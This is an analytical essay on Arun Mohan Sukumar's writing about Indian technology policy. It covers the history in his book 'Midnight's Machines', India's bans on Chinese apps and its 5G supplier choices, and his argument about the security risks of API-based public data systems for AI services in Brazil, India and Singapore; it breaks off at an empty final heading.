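# Arun Mohan Sukumar on technology, US–China rivalry and India's options

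## Sukumar's career and his history of technology in India, to 2019

Arun Mohan Sukumar is an Indian lawyer and scholar of international relations who writes about technology, cyber security and how states try to agree on rules for both. Much of his work concerns India's position between the United States and China, whose companies supply a large share of the digital technology that other countries use. His history of Indian technology policy, *Midnight's Machines* (2019), covers how governments after independence in 1947 dealt with machines from solar stoves to computer networks.

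India is a middle power, a state with much economic sovereignty and strong regional influence that can shape some global rules but is not a great power. Middle powers rarely choose technology on price and quality alone. Many lean towards techno-nationalism, the view that a nation's security and standing depend on its own technological capacity, and base policy on it. They also have to deal with platform power, the influence that companies gain by running digital services on which users, businesses and governments depend. India usually handles larger states through strategic autonomy, its policy of working with several powers without binding itself to any of them. Its diplomats developed that policy in dealing with arms, oil and nuclear tests, and it is not obvious that it would work for data and software.

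Sukumar took a law degree at NALSAR University of Law in Hyderabad, and a master's and a doctorate at the Fletcher School of Tufts University in the United States. By 2015 he had also been a journalist and a senior fellow at National Law University Delhi. He headed the Technology Initiative of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a Delhi think tank, from 2015 to 2019, according to his author page on the Indian business site Founding Fuel, *Arun Mohan Sukumar*. In 2017 he was a member of a group that India's National Security Advisor had set up on "cyber norms", rules of conduct for states and businesses in cyberspace. An earlier biography, on the World Economic Forum's *A glimpse into the future of the digital economy*, lists him as a legal expert to the United Nations expert group on cyber norms and as a non-governmental member of an Indian delegation. He later taught at Leiden University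 in the Netherlands and has since moved back to India, where he is an assistant professor of international relations at Ashoka University, according to the university's *Arun Sukumar*.

### Strategic autonomy before 2020

According to the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026), Jaswant Singh, a member of the cabinet, had already expressed the substance of the policy when he defended India's 1998 nuclear tests. He argued that the global nuclear order discriminated against India and that the country had a right to determine its own security needs. Shyam Saran, then India's Foreign Secretary, gave the policy its name in the mid-2000s.

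Samir Saran, then president of ORF, discussed strategic autonomy in the World Economic Forum's *Q&A* (2019), where the views are his, not Sukumar's. He described it as the successor to non-alignment. India had refused to join either bloc during the Cold War; afterwards it wanted new partners but also independence from the demands of a US-led order. He said ties with Russia and Iran let India take part in developments from which Western powers were absent.

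Saran worried that the government might confuse strategic autonomy with "strategic ambiguity". A state can keep several partners and still say plainly what it wants, but he thought India had avoided the question of data at the World Trade Organization, in the G20 and in Asian trade talks. The digital economy would take shape without India if Delhi could not decide. He wanted India to name its core interests and find coalitions to advance them. He also opposed leaving matters to American companies. Digital platforms, he said, had taken away governments' agency over their own populations and businesses "overnight", and no government of more than a billion people would hand the management of its democracy to firms half a world away. This was why India quarrelled with Washington over data localisation, the requirement that companies store data inside the country.

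A state that wants something from several partners has reasons to keep each of them unsure of its position, so autonomy is harder to separate from ambiguity in a negotiation than in an interview. Sukumar's commentary from these years covers one such case, the argument over who should govern the internet. The United States favoured a "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers and civic groups make the rules alongside governments. Russia and China preferred a multilateral one, in which governments decide. In June 2015 India's technology minister endorsed the multistakeholder model in Buenos Aires. Weeks later India signed a declaration of the BRICS group (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) that stressed the role of governments and the UN.

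In *India's Internet Diplomacy*, a July 2015 commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sukumar argued that the first statement better reflected India's position. He took its endorsement of a multistakeholder policy to be strategic, because almost nobody inside India was demanding one. In his view, India was offering to lend democratic legitimacy to American leadership in cyberspace, provided that neither businesses nor governments captured the internet's critical infrastructure. He thought the BRICS statement showed only how hard Russia and China made it for India to hold this new stance, and Indian negotiators had already softened the text. He still urged Delhi to adopt a coherent policy that went "beyond the embrace of labels". Saran made much the same complaint four years later.

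By early 2016 he was warmer towards hedging. In The Wire's *India eyes Russia as it makes the first move on the chessboard* he reported that Indian officials felt the United States had undervalued their overture while signing a far-reaching cyber security agreement with China. India still supported the multistakeholder model. At a UN review in New York, it had asked the drafters to replace every "multilateral" with "multi-stakeholder", according to the outgoing head of the body that runs the internet's naming system. Indian officials told Sukumar that this support was also a bargaining chip. But Delhi was now also negotiating a memorandum on information security with Moscow, and he thought a deal might help India join the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls (government restrictions on selling or transferring a technology or material abroad). He called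 this "smart cyber-politics" and advised India to court the widest possible set of partners. Both articles are about states and institutions, and they hardly mention the American platform companies that concerned Saran so much.

### The argument of *Midnight's Machines*

The book turns from diplomacy to what the Indian state did with technology at home. In *India's Tryst with Technology*, a review for India Today, Perur (2020) notes that Indians have met new technology almost entirely through the state, and that Sukumar tells this story through prime ministers and a few energetic technocrats. Sukumar accuses them of inconsistency. According to the publisher's summary of his book, politicians asked citizens to develop a scientific temper but also to beware of becoming enslaved to technology. They staged space launches as spectacle while praising *jugaad*, the cheap improvised fix. From Jawaharlal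 Nehru to Narendra Modi, they tried to modernise the nation "on its own terms and with little success".

Aravindan Neelakandan's hostile Swarajya article, *This political history of technology in India couldn't resist stereotypes*, quotes the book at length and gives the fullest view of how its argument runs from one government to the next. Nehru, prime minister until 1964, believed in science, but Sukumar attributes to the Nehruvian tradition a fear that technology would easily overwhelm Indians at the margins of society and leave them "chained to it". Nehru's government favoured dams and heavy industry. In 1961 the Planning Commission invited the economist Ernst Schumacher, who recommended labour-intensive technology close to nature and suggested that every Indian who could handle a seedling plant one tree a year for five years. Nehru's advisers rejected his recommendations.

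Nehru's daughter Indira Gandhi made more use of these ideas as prime minister in the 1970s, after Schumacher's *Small Is Beautiful* had made "appropriate technology" fashionable in the West. Sukumar writes that Schumacher's "foolish romanticism" gave her government a story to cover up its failure to industrialise. He adds that the same counter-culture brought computing closer to the individual in the United States, but in India it helped the bureaucracy keep everyday technologies away from people. Indira's son Rajiv Gandhi, who took office in 1984, told Indians to welcome the computer. Modi, in power since 2014, goes further and wants technology in farming, fisheries, policing and even prisons, because he believes connectivity and data can help the people whom the state serves worst. Sukumar thinks Modi was also lucky to arrive at a "sweet spot" in India's quest for machines. The book portrays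 Nehru's Congress party as worried that technology corrupts, and Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) as welcoming the disruption it brings.

### The solar cooker

In *The cooker affair*, an extract from the book, Sukumar (2020) recounts the failure of a solar cooker designed by the National Physical Laboratory in Delhi. President Rajendra Prasad had given the laboratory a prototype and asked a head of Tata Steel to help with development. The laboratory expected to sell the cooker for 50 rupees. On 21 March 1952 the Times of India reported that Nehru had eaten vegetables cooked on it the night before. Shanti Swarup Bhatnagar, who directed the laboratory's parent council, boasted of a "worldwide stir". India gave the design to Egypt free of charge. Southern Rhodesia ordered four cookers to see if they could replace wood stoves, but never ordered more. Four years after the dinner, the Times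 of India called the cooker an "utter failure".

The cooker failed for mundane reasons. Few villagers could afford 50 rupees. It was useless just after sunrise, when most labourers left for work, and cooking with it took a great deal of effort for little food. Sukumar also finds it bizarre that the scientists let the reflectors gather dust to imitate rural conditions, though that sounds like a fair test of something meant for villages. He does acknowledge that the project had a rationale. India had plenty of sun, imported nearly all its crude oil, and burned cow dung for fuel when its fields needed it as manure. He attributes the failure to haste. Politicians wanted a homegrown success, and eminent scientists, two of whom were also secretaries to the government, went along.

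He then draws large conclusions from the failure. In his account, scientists learned that public attention brought public blame, and retreated to their laboratories. The laboratory's director, K.S. Krishnan, lost interest in anything technological, and by 1963 the government had asked the physicist Patrick Blackett to review the laboratory. Sukumar concludes that the distance between citizens and technology grew.

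The early enthusiasm is well attested; *The poor woman's energy* (2023), a study of solar devices in international development, also records the dinner and describes Nehru as "a keen solar booster". The consequences are harder to establish. The estimate that the affair set applied science back by a decade comes from a single account that Sukumar quotes, and he concedes that Indians had been debating the brain drain since independence. The dates also count against the book's claim, as Neelakandan summarises it, that the cooker's failure turned Nehru towards big industrial projects. Nehru was already calling the Bhakra dam holier than any temple or mosque in 1954, two years before the newspaper wrote the cooker off. The affair may well have made scientists cautious about household products, but it can hardly explain the dams.

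### Computers, from menace to mission

According to the publisher's summary of the book, in the 1970s the Indian state hid its failure to build computers by denouncing them as expensive machines that destroyed jobs. In the 1980s it asked the public to embrace computers and met fierce resistance.

Narsimhiah Seshagiri, a government scientist, drafted the policy behind the reversal. He had impressed Rajiv Gandhi by computerising the results of the 1982 Asian Games, and had the draft ready when Gandhi took office. The policy let in foreign equipment and expertise, and the price of personal computers fell steeply. In another extract, Scroll.in's *India built a visionary nationwide computer network*, Sukumar describes how left-wing intellectuals and senior scientists attacked the policy. They said India would be left with "screwdriver technology", the assembly of imported parts, and that American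 firms would hire its programmers as cheap labour. The attacks were so strong that Gandhi considered abolishing his own Department of Electronics. Well before the 1989 election, his advisers told him that talk of computers was hurting the party.

It is unclear how far the state was responsible for this. Another writer on Scroll.in describes violent protests in 1963, when the Life Insurance Corporation installed a computer in its Mumbai office, and a 1969 government committee that found computers would have no major effect on jobs. Workers therefore feared computers before the campaign of the 1970s, which perhaps confirmed their suspicion more than it created it.

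Seshagiri's larger project was NICNET, a network joining government offices across the country. It would cost 2.4 billion rupees over three years, and the finance minister advised him to build it first and ask the cabinet afterwards. NICNET launched in 1987. It ran from a master earth station in Delhi through regional hubs with Japanese S-1000 computers, and by satellite to personal computers in the states and districts. By 1989 it reached nearly every district. Officials could search for information held anywhere on the network. Ministries used it to monitor reservoir levels and map mineral deposits, courts used it to look up precedents, and two television journalists used it to report the 1991 election with live figures.

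Sukumar asks why all this produced no computing revolution and no Indian Google. He points out that the Apple II had put databases within reach of American classrooms, while Rajiv Gandhi's machines sat in district offices. He blames command and control. A small circle in the Prime Minister's Office made the decisions without consulting the state governments, even as regional parties were gaining strength, and the states refused to share data until the central government agreed to pay all the costs. This explanation is convincing on the network's trouble with the states but much weaker on why households did not buy computers. Incomes and telephone lines must also have mattered, and Sukumar himself mentions that dial-up access was unreliable even in the big cities.

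### Self-reliance and the book's critics

On self-reliance, Sukumar says directly that the cooker's failure dimmed the prospects of homemade technology. He reports the "screwdriver" complaint without adopting it. The cooker was Indian and failed because it did not suit the people meant to use it. NICNET depended on foreign machines and transformed the work of officials, but still excluded citizens. These cases suggest, though Sukumar does not say so, that who controlled the equipment and for whom mattered more than where it came from. A techno-nationalist policy that counts only domestic production would not account for this. Neither case involves a foreign supplier cutting India off, so neither shows how much dependence a country can safely accept.

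Neelakandan writes that India came to depend on Soviet technology under Indira Gandhi, and that Soviet aid pressed inferior equipment on it. He thinks including this case would have helped the book. His main objection is to the contrast between Congress and the BJP, which he considers a forced binary. Sukumar traces Modi's outlook to Madan Mohan Malaviya, a leader of the independence movement, and Neelakandan says he neglects closer influences such as the rocket engineer and later president A.P.J. Abdul Kalam. Neelakandan writes as a partisan, and calls the book a new front against the BJP. But he identifies a real inconsistency, since Sukumar also writes that the Hindu nationalist movement behind the party "has no particular affinity towards technology".

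Aasim Khan makes a more serious criticism in *A Mechanical History of India* (Khan, 2020). He admires the book's archival work and the sweep of its story but finds that it "fails to provoke deeper debate about causality and power". The cooker chapter supports his criticism, because it presents one event after another and leaves the reader to assume that the first caused the second. Sukumar does not seem to have published a reply to either review.

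A later history, *Computing in the Age of Decolonization* by Dwaipayan Banerjee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, centres on power. In a May 2026 interview with MIT News, *The tech revolution that wasn't*, he calls the early part of this history "very much an external constraint story". Engineers at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research completed India's first working computer, the TIFRAC, in 1960, using the same type of memory as IBM's best machines. The US government guarded blueprints that would have helped them, because computing was tied to defence and India was not a reliable ally. Then IBM's programming language FORTRAN turned out to need four times the TIFRAC's memory. The engineers had planned to import more, but after the foreign exchange crisis of 1958, US-led creditors made rescue loans conditional on opening Indian markets to Western capital. The extra memory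 became unaffordable, and the TIFRAC was obsolete almost as soon as it was finished.

Sukumar's publisher describes the state's "failure at building computers", while Banerjee insists that the engineers made no mistake. The two accounts conflict less than this suggests, because Banerjee mostly explains why India did not become a maker of computers, and Sukumar why its citizens were slow to trust and use them. Banerjee's evidence is more directly useful to a country choosing between American and Chinese suppliers, since consulting Indian citizens would not have got India an American blueprint. But domestic choices also matter in his account. India expelled IBM in 1978, which he says no other country managed, and this made room for its own manufacturers. By then a new group was arguing for quick profits from software services, which seemed less painful than spending a decade or more building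 factories and research, and the government's ambition faded.

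## Chinese apps, American platforms and India's choice, 2020 to 2022

Four decades after expelling IBM, India shut out a much larger group of technology companies from China. On 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley, on their disputed Himalayan border, and 20 Indian soldiers died. On 29 June, the IT ministry blocked 59 mobile apps. The list in the Press Information Bureau's *Government of India Bans 59 mobile apps which are prejudicial to sovereignty* (2020) includes the short-video app TikTok, the messaging service WeChat, the clothing shop Shein and several tools for cleaning up a phone's memory.

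The ministry acted under section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which allows the government to block online services on grounds of security and public order. It cited complaints that apps were "stealing and surreptitiously transmitting users' data" to servers abroad, where people hostile to India could mine it and build profiles from it. The notice did not mention China. In the Brookings podcast *India's technology competition with China*, Pranay Kotasthane of the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, points out that the government released no data or white paper to support the charge. The order was not public either. The law firm Linklaters, in *Chinese apps banned as border tensions rise*, thought it "not obvious" how most of the apps, given what they did, could endanger India's sovereignty or defence. TikTok's Indian arm denied sharing user information with any foreign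 government, according to the Lowy Institute's *India's TikTok stars*.

In July the ministry blocked 47 clones of the apps on the first list, according to DW's *India bans more Chinese apps amid border row*. In September it blocked another 118, which JURIST's *India bans 118 Chinese mobile apps for alleged privacy and security breaches* (2020) described as an effort to put pressure on Chinese technology companies. On 14 February 2022 it added 54 more, for a total of 321, according to India Briefing's *India Bans 54 More Chinese Apps, Cites Security Concerns*. By then the ministry was blunter about its reasons, saying that the apps sent data to servers in a "hostile country", as quoted in South Asia Monitor's *India bans 54 more Chinese apps; says data being misused* (2022). Table.Media's *India bans more Chinese apps* (2022) noted that some of the 54 were apparently copies of apps already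 available in India in the summer of 2020. Blocking an app by name may therefore not have kept its makers or imitators out for long.

The government was less direct about telecom networks. In December 2019 the communications minister said that any company, including China's Huawei, could take part in India's trials of 5G, the next generation of mobile networks. Huawei reportedly offered a "no backdoor" agreement under which Delhi could expel it if serious evidence of a security breach emerged. Two official committees then reviewed the question, the second drawn from the home ministry and the Intelligence Bureau. On 4 May 2021 the telecom department approved trials by four operators, none using Chinese technology, as Telangana Today's *DoT approves telcos' applications for 5G trials* (2021) reported. The suppliers were Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and India's state-owned C-DOT, and the operator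 Reliance Jio would also test its own equipment. The department gave no security reason. It said it had followed the operators' choice of partners, according to the Free Press Journal's *Telecom Department gives go-ahead for 5G technology to start trials*.

A May 2021 commentary from ORF, Sukumar's former employer, treated the decision as the end of a long ambiguity that India had maintained to strengthen its bargaining position. The outcome was clear, but Delhi kept some of the ambiguity by officially leaving the choice to the operators and never formally banning Huawei. The border clash was only one cause. In April 2020, two months before the clash, India had begun to require government approval for all investment from bordering countries. During an earlier standoff with China, at Doklam in 2017, the defence ministry had told soldiers on the border to delete a number of Chinese apps.

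### The means for interference

Sukumar had studied Chinese technology companies before the bans, analysing the privacy policies of Huawei and the phone maker Vivo in a 2017 paper. In *The Specter of Chinese Interference*, Sukumar and Deo (2021) consider how China could use digital platforms to sway Indian elections. Most of their evidence dates from before June 2020. They say at the outset that they have no "smoking gun" showing that Beijing had interfered in an Indian campaign or planned to.

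Sukumar and Deo thought China's influence campaigns were becoming more like Russia's. Beijing had long used paid newspaper supplements, Confucius Institutes and the Chinese diaspora to improve its image abroad, whereas Russian campaigns tried to set people against one another. In 2019 Twitter and Facebook removed thousands of fake accounts and pages, linked to Chinese actors, that had tried to sow discord over the Hong Kong protests. In Taiwan, fake activity on Facebook and elsewhere helped the 2018 mayoral campaign of a politician friendlier to Beijing, and false stories about President Tsai Ing-wen circulated before the 2020 election. Sukumar and Deo acknowledge that the evidence of Beijing's role in Taiwan was circumstantial.

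India's own parties were already the country's main producers of political disinformation, which made it an easy target because a foreign campaign would have been hard to tell apart from theirs. The parties' "IT cells" combined data from social media with electoral rolls, electricity bills and ration cards, and wrote messages for particular communities. Shortly before the 2019 general election, Facebook took down nearly 700 pages and accounts with links to the two largest parties.

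Chinese apps had spread quickly. They made up 18 of the 100 most downloaded apps on Google's Indian store in 2017 and 44 a year later. TikTok launched in early 2018 and reached more than a third of Indian smartphone users by the end of 2019. Sukumar and Deo were most concerned about small towns and the countryside, which the Delhi-centred national media rarely cover. Helo, a social network, worked in at least 15 Indian languages, and UC News had 100 million downloads. Young rural users were getting their news from services that India's security agencies had no capacity to monitor. Even parties that had called for a ban on Chinese apps used them to campaign to reach this audience, and one national party offered to field a TikTok star in a 2019 state election.

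The companies also controlled what users saw. In December 2019, during protests against India's new citizenship law, moderators at the streaming app BIGO Live had instructions to "reduce visibility" of protest videos. This is the closest Sukumar and Deo come to direct evidence of political manipulation on a Chinese app in India, but it is ambiguous. Hiding the videos would have suited the Modi government, whose law the protesters opposed, and a company worried about its Indian business might have done it without instructions from Beijing. Sukumar and Deo say it was unclear where the Indian offices of Chinese platforms got such guidelines.

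Sukumar and Deo then consider what Beijing might want, for which there is less evidence. Beijing might exploit religious tension. In April 2020 accounts run from Pakistan were posing as prominent Arabs to inflame Hindus and Muslims, and Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, followed one that posed as an Omani princess. Sukumar and Deo found no evidence that Chinese actors had created or amplified these accounts, but thought the matter deserved further inquiry. Beijing might also protect its investments, at least $8 billion over three years, by cultivating politicians in the Indian states. In 2016 the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh secured a deal for a Chinese firm to mine in a district that his party had lost, and Huawei reportedly paid for Indian telecom regulators to attend a conference in China. Businesses everywhere court officials in this way, and they don't need an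 app to do it. Finally, Sukumar and Deo conjecture that if a politician campaigned hard against China, Beijing might do in an Indian general election what it seems to have done in Taiwan.

The evidence therefore shows the means and some possible motives for interference, but no actual interference. Sukumar and Deo conclude that the preconditions were in place, "just as they were" before Russia's operation in the 2016 American election. But Russia did not own the platforms it used, and the Chinese disinformation campaigns that Sukumar and Deo document ran mostly on Twitter and Facebook. Their best answer to this objection is that governments, fact-checkers and the American companies had learned to look for such campaigns, while hardly anyone was watching Chinese apps in Indian languages. This is a good argument for more monitoring, but it gives less support to the idea that a hostile state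 needs to own the platform.

Sukumar and Deo did not recommend a ban. They wanted the Election Commission's information security chief to bring state election officials, intelligence officers and police together to track foreign campaigns in local languages. They also wanted India to support the Paris Call, a non-binding 2018 declaration whose aims include preventing election interference and which is open to companies as well as governments. This fits Sukumar's advice to Delhi since 2015 to support multistakeholder rules. Finally, they proposed that Modi raise the Chinese platforms in his informal summits with Xi Jinping, because they expected companies with so much business in India to fear for their reputation. That pressure depended on the companies' Indian business, most of which the ban took away. Sukumar and Deo call the ban an "extraordinary measure" without saying whether it was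 right, and they warn that India still depended on Chinese supply chains and cheap handsets.

### West or east

Sukumar's other 2021 chapter, "Look West or Look East? India at the Crossroads of Cyberspace", appeared in *The Oxford Handbook of Cyber Security*, alongside chapters on China, Israel and Japan. Ashoka University lists it without an abstract, and which course he recommends is not clear from the title. His only other listed publication from these years, a 2022 conference paper, covers the automated detection of cyber threats and its implications for states' legal duties.

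India's National Cyber Security Coordinator, Rajesh Pant, similarly said that cyberspace was becoming increasingly bipolar and that India had to decide its position, according to ORCA's *Balancing East and West*. Burrows and Mueller-Kaler (2021) found in *India's quest for digital sovereignty* that many Indian experts disliked being told to choose. Kotasthane thinks India wants the United States to win the technology competition, because Indians are more comfortable with the values that come with Silicon Valley's money and the United States is not an adversary. He would still work with Chinese companies on anything that is not critical, including many chips, because China built up its own industry by working with American companies. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, the other guest on the Brookings podcast, doubts that critical and non-critical areas are so easy to separate. She says that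 Beijing has shown it can use all sorts of exchanges as weapons, and that India should ask in each area what it would do if China cut it off. She also worries that an escalating contest between the two powers would hurt India whichever side it preferred.

The ORF commentary notes that India's telecom industry was in financial trouble and already had partnerships with Huawei, and that poorer countries often chose Chinese equipment because it was more cost-effective. Delhi accepted the extra cost of avoiding Chinese equipment for 5G. It does not seem to have settled its wider approach, since a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper still found "considerable ambiguity" in India's cyber doctrine.

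### Whether the bans brought autonomy

The obvious objection to the bans is that they moved Indians from Chinese platforms to American ones. The finance writer Byrne Hobart raised it within weeks in Palladium's *India's TikTok Ban Is a Step Toward Digital Sovereignty*, writing that the alternatives to Chinese apps were generally American, so a retaliatory ban "means choosing which superpower to be a vassal to". Indian apps benefited at first. Chingari had 10 million downloads in June 2020, and Trell passed 12 million after the ban, according to ISAS (2020). Another was adding 100,000 users an hour. But TikTok had paid for its growth with heavy advertising that no Indian start-up could afford, and within days Facebook brought its own competing service to India. People join a social network because others are already on it, so a company with a large audience can fill a gap much faster than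 a new one. Sukumar and Deo had called the Indian market a "two-horse race" between Chinese and American companies, but they do not discuss what happens when one side leaves.

India had far more alternatives in telecom equipment than in social media. Without Huawei, operators could still buy from suppliers in Sweden, Finland or South Korea, and India had developers of its own. A country loses little autonomy by excluding one supplier when several others are available. Hobart thought Reliance Jio, with nearly 400 million subscribers and a promise of "made-in-India" 5G, showed that a state can protect a national champion even if it cannot create one by decree. Jio was less self-reliant than this suggests, because Facebook and Google were among the outside investors who had just put $20 billion into it.

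Defenders of the bans can reply that dependence on China was always more dangerous than dependence on the United States. China had soldiers on India's border, and, as the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must focus on digital infrastructure, data protection laws* pointed out, its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work. A country that cannot get rid of every dependence may reasonably start with the one on its adversary. "Chinese companies can't really be global if they lose out on India," the China scholar Rush Doshi told Dhume (2020), in *What Beijing Lost With Its Border Clash Blunder*, and he expected that other countries could copy the ban. A month later the United States gave TikTok 45 days to find an American buyer or shut down, so this time a middle power had acted first. Rajeev and Nachiappan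 (2020), in *Tik-Tok-ed*, cautioned that the bans were less certain to make China any less assertive.

This is a strong argument that the bans made India safer, but it does not address the American platform power that Samir Saran had complained of in 2019. Indian writers were still complaining of it years later. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) compared Facebook to the fortified trading towns of the colonial era, and a commentator in NDTV's *Who Moved My Tech?* wrote that the dominance of "largely American systems" limited the hope of a multipolar world. The government's version of self-reliance does not rule out this dependence. One of the government's aims in AI is to get big cloud companies to build more data centres in India, according to the AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy*. The Hindustan Times piece had proposed a different remedy in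 August 2020, a data protection law stricter than Europe's. Unlike a ban on Chinese apps, such a law could govern data collection by American companies such as Facebook as well as by Chinese ones.

Chinese influence campaigns reached India despite its app bans. The Strategist's *Beijing's online influence operations along the India–China border* describes coordinated social media campaigns before and during the 2024 general election that played up the ethnic conflict in the north-eastern state of Manipur and attacked the BJP. Sukumar and Deo had anticipated both themes, but the campaigns cannot have relied on the platforms that worried them most, TikTok and Helo, because India had blocked both almost four years earlier. It is unclear whether such campaigns change any votes. Shah, in *Understanding the PRC's Information Operations Against India*, considers them consequential for India's stability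 but finds their success difficult to quantify.

The app bans did little about hardware. By Ray's figures, India imported $5.38 billion worth of chips in 2021, including $4.25 billion worth from China.

The United States eventually settled on a change of owner for TikTok. A joint venture with mostly American and other non-Chinese owners took over the app's US operations and user data, and in July 2026 the United States lifted its ban on TikTok on federal devices, according to The Pioneer's *US lifts TikTok ban on government devices* (2026). India could have demanded a similar change and let its users keep the app. But Hobart noted in 2020 that the United States had several companies able to run a business of TikTok's size. India had few, and the most likely buyer of an Indian TikTok might well have been American.

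The government has kept using the legal power behind the bans, and not only against Chinese apps. In June 2026 it invoked section 69A against Telegram, a messaging service with no Chinese owner, over cheating in the national entrance exam for medical colleges. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Why Does India Keep Banning Apps?* that the action revived the argument over transparency and proportionality.

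## AI services and the security dilemma of middle powers, 2023

While India was blocking apps to stop Chinese companies from collecting its citizens' data, its government was building systems to share such data with companies it trusted. Sukumar (2023), in *The middleware dilemma of middle powers*, examines the risks of these systems in Brazil, India and Singapore, mainly in health care. Cristiano, Broeders and colleagues published the chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and International Conflict in Cyberspace*, a book that grew out of a September 2021 conference and had funding from the Dutch foreign ministry. Sukumar was writing in 2022, when governments had announced many AI services but were running few.

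### How a shortage of doctors becomes a security problem

Large developing countries have long struggled to train enough doctors, and training teachers and lawyers is also expensive. Many of these countries hope to "leapfrog", or adopt a new technology without first using the older, costlier one. By Sukumar's count, at least 54 countries had announced or were preparing national AI strategies, and several middle powers presented AI as a way to cope with shortages in health care and education. He expects some governments to use "bots" in place of professionals they cannot afford to train.

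These services need data, and governments hold a great deal of it. A government can publish datasets for companies to use, or it can share data through its digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared digital systems that a state sets up or backs and on which others build services. India's DPI includes Aadhaar, a biometric identity system, and the Unified Payments Interface, which handles instant transfers. Outside programs connect to such systems through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are specified ways for one program to request data or functions from another. A start-up's diagnostic app, for example, might use an API to request a patient's scans.

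Sukumar uses "middleware" for the public standards and interfaces that connect state-held or personal data to outside applications. He thinks many states will prefer middleware to publishing whole datasets, because it lets them decide what each company sees, for how long and for what purpose, and withdraw permission later. They can also demand affordable services in return.

Every program with permission to connect is also a possible way in for an attacker. A government cannot see how well each company protects its own end, and it is often unclear who must act after an attack through an API. Developers abandon old APIs that still work and may still leak data, which engineers call "zombie" APIs. Designers also tend to collect more data than they need. AI increases the risk because training a model takes large amounts of data and few people supervise what passes between the service and its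 users. An intruder could steal records, take a service offline or corrupt the data from which a model learns, so that it gives wrong answers. Sukumar warns that people could die if this happened in health or transport.

Sukumar uses the term "middleware dilemma" for the choice between opening public data systems to promote AI services and keeping them secure. The dilemma is worst for large emerging economies, which need the services most and have the least money to protect them.

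The choice may be less stark than this suggests. Sukumar describes "clean rooms", closed environments in which outsiders can train a model on public data without taking any of it away, but he does not consider how far they would ease the dilemma. Clean rooms would protect the training data better than handing it over would. But a finished diagnostic service would still need a patient's records whenever someone used it, so some exposure would remain.

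### Rented American tools

A start-up building a health app may be unable to train its own model. It can rent machine-learning tools from Google, Amazon or Microsoft, which also work through APIs, and Sukumar thinks many companies will do so. An Indian patient's data might then travel from a government database to an American company's servers. He treats this as a security problem, and repeats the criticism that cloud companies leave their customers to bear the cost of attacks. He says little about how relying on these tools affects a country's independence, although it adds to the platform power of American companies. ORF Middle East's *Technology sovereignty after conflict* addresses that question and warns that processing health and public-service data on foreign-owned platforms becomes "a vector for intelligence exposure" in a crisis.

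Sukumar also worries that developers do not understand the tools they rent. He cites a 2021 study in which Chengcheng Wan and colleagues examined 360 applications that used such tools. Developers routinely picked the wrong tool, for example one that classifies an image when they needed one that finds objects within it. Many also treated a probability as a yes or no, which in a medical service could turn a moderate risk of disease into a diagnosis.

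The study does not really support his conclusion that this ecosystem is "ripe for exploitation". The errors he reports made applications less accurate but did not let anyone break in. *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses* (2025), a later catalogue, gives the example of developers sending documents one at a time instead of in batches. This makes a service slow and expensive, but it does not let anyone break in either. Developers who are careless about accuracy may well be careless about security too, but that would need separate evidence.

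### Brazil, Singapore and India

Brazil has had a universal health system since 1988 and began to build specialised national databases in 1993, but these could not easily exchange data. The pandemic sped up efforts to connect them. A National Health Data Network, planned as a pilot in one state in March 2020, became a nationwide system for sharing information about the virus. From July 2020, every public and private laboratory had to submit its test results to the network. The health ministry later offered APIs for vaccination records, pharmacy stocks and primary care. Sukumar expects cities and local clinics to open their own APIs to companies and research institutes. He sees this as the design's weakness, because a small municipality is unlikely to test its API as thoroughly as a national agency would, yet that API may provide access to a national database.

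Singapore already had well-organised data. Its open data portal dates from 2011. In October 2021 the health ministry issued non-binding guidelines on AI in health care, which advise developers to disguise personal details, watch for maliciously altered data, and plan for switching the AI off and returning to "analogue protocols". Two weeks later the government put 40 health datasets on the portal, and by early 2022 the portal offered more than 100, on subjects such as cancer rates, vaccination and hospital facilities.

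Sukumar thinks the Singapore model relies heavily on companies to regulate themselves. Singapore is small and wealthy enough to monitor them, but a poorer country that copied the portal might have neither a strong regulator nor careful companies. The datasets he lists are mostly statistics about the population, so tampering is the main danger and theft a lesser one. He expects tampering to do more damage once such portals supply live data, because regulators would have to catch it immediately.

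India planned to set the rules for health data centrally. A 2018 strategy paper proposed a National Health Stack, with health IDs, patient records and registries of doctors at the bottom and apps from public bodies and companies at the top. A set of APIs between them, the Unified Health Interface, would determine who could see a patient's data and in how much detail. Specialised "data fiduciaries" would manage the patient's consent. Progress was slow, because health belongs to the states under India's constitution and they were reluctant to support a national scheme, as they had been to share data with NICNET in the 1980s. Big hospital groups also resisted standard records. The government then used its pandemic apps for contact tracing and vaccination to get the project moving again. AI tools to support doctors' decisions were due in the project's fourth year.

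Sukumar grants that India's approach looks tightly controlled, but he objects that the government answers to no one outside itself for how it designs and runs the APIs. It had used executive power to push people into Aadhaar and the contact-tracing app, and its officials had failed to respond to serious security incidents. If researchers and companies cannot question the state, they will also find it hard to investigate a breach. He made a similar charge of command and control against NICNET in *Midnight's Machines*.

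All three countries had already suffered attacks. Thieves took personal information on 1.5 million patients from SingHealth in Singapore in 2018, and hackers hit Brazil's health ministry and its vaccination data in December 2021. Sukumar writes that India's Aadhaar database suffered a serious breach, but the headline he cites says only that Chinese hackers "targeted" it. He does not show that any of these attackers came in through an API or affected an AI service, so the danger to AI services was still a forecast in 2022. He also could not tell whether Brazil's pilot projects in AI diagnosis had used the new APIs.

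At the end of the chapter, Sukumar discloses that he volunteers for iSPIRT, a non-profit group in Bengaluru that developed some of the API-based infrastructure for the Indian government. He says he has no part in any technical or policy work on digital health data, and reports no conflict of interest. He is harsher about India's government than about Brazil's or Singapore's, so the chapter is hardly an advertisement for iSPIRT's work. The connection is more relevant to his assumptions. He considers it "highly likely" that middle powers will build AI services on this kind of infrastructure, and gives little thought to the possibility that a government might keep its most sensitive databases closed and spend the money on training nurses.

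### The attacks of 2026

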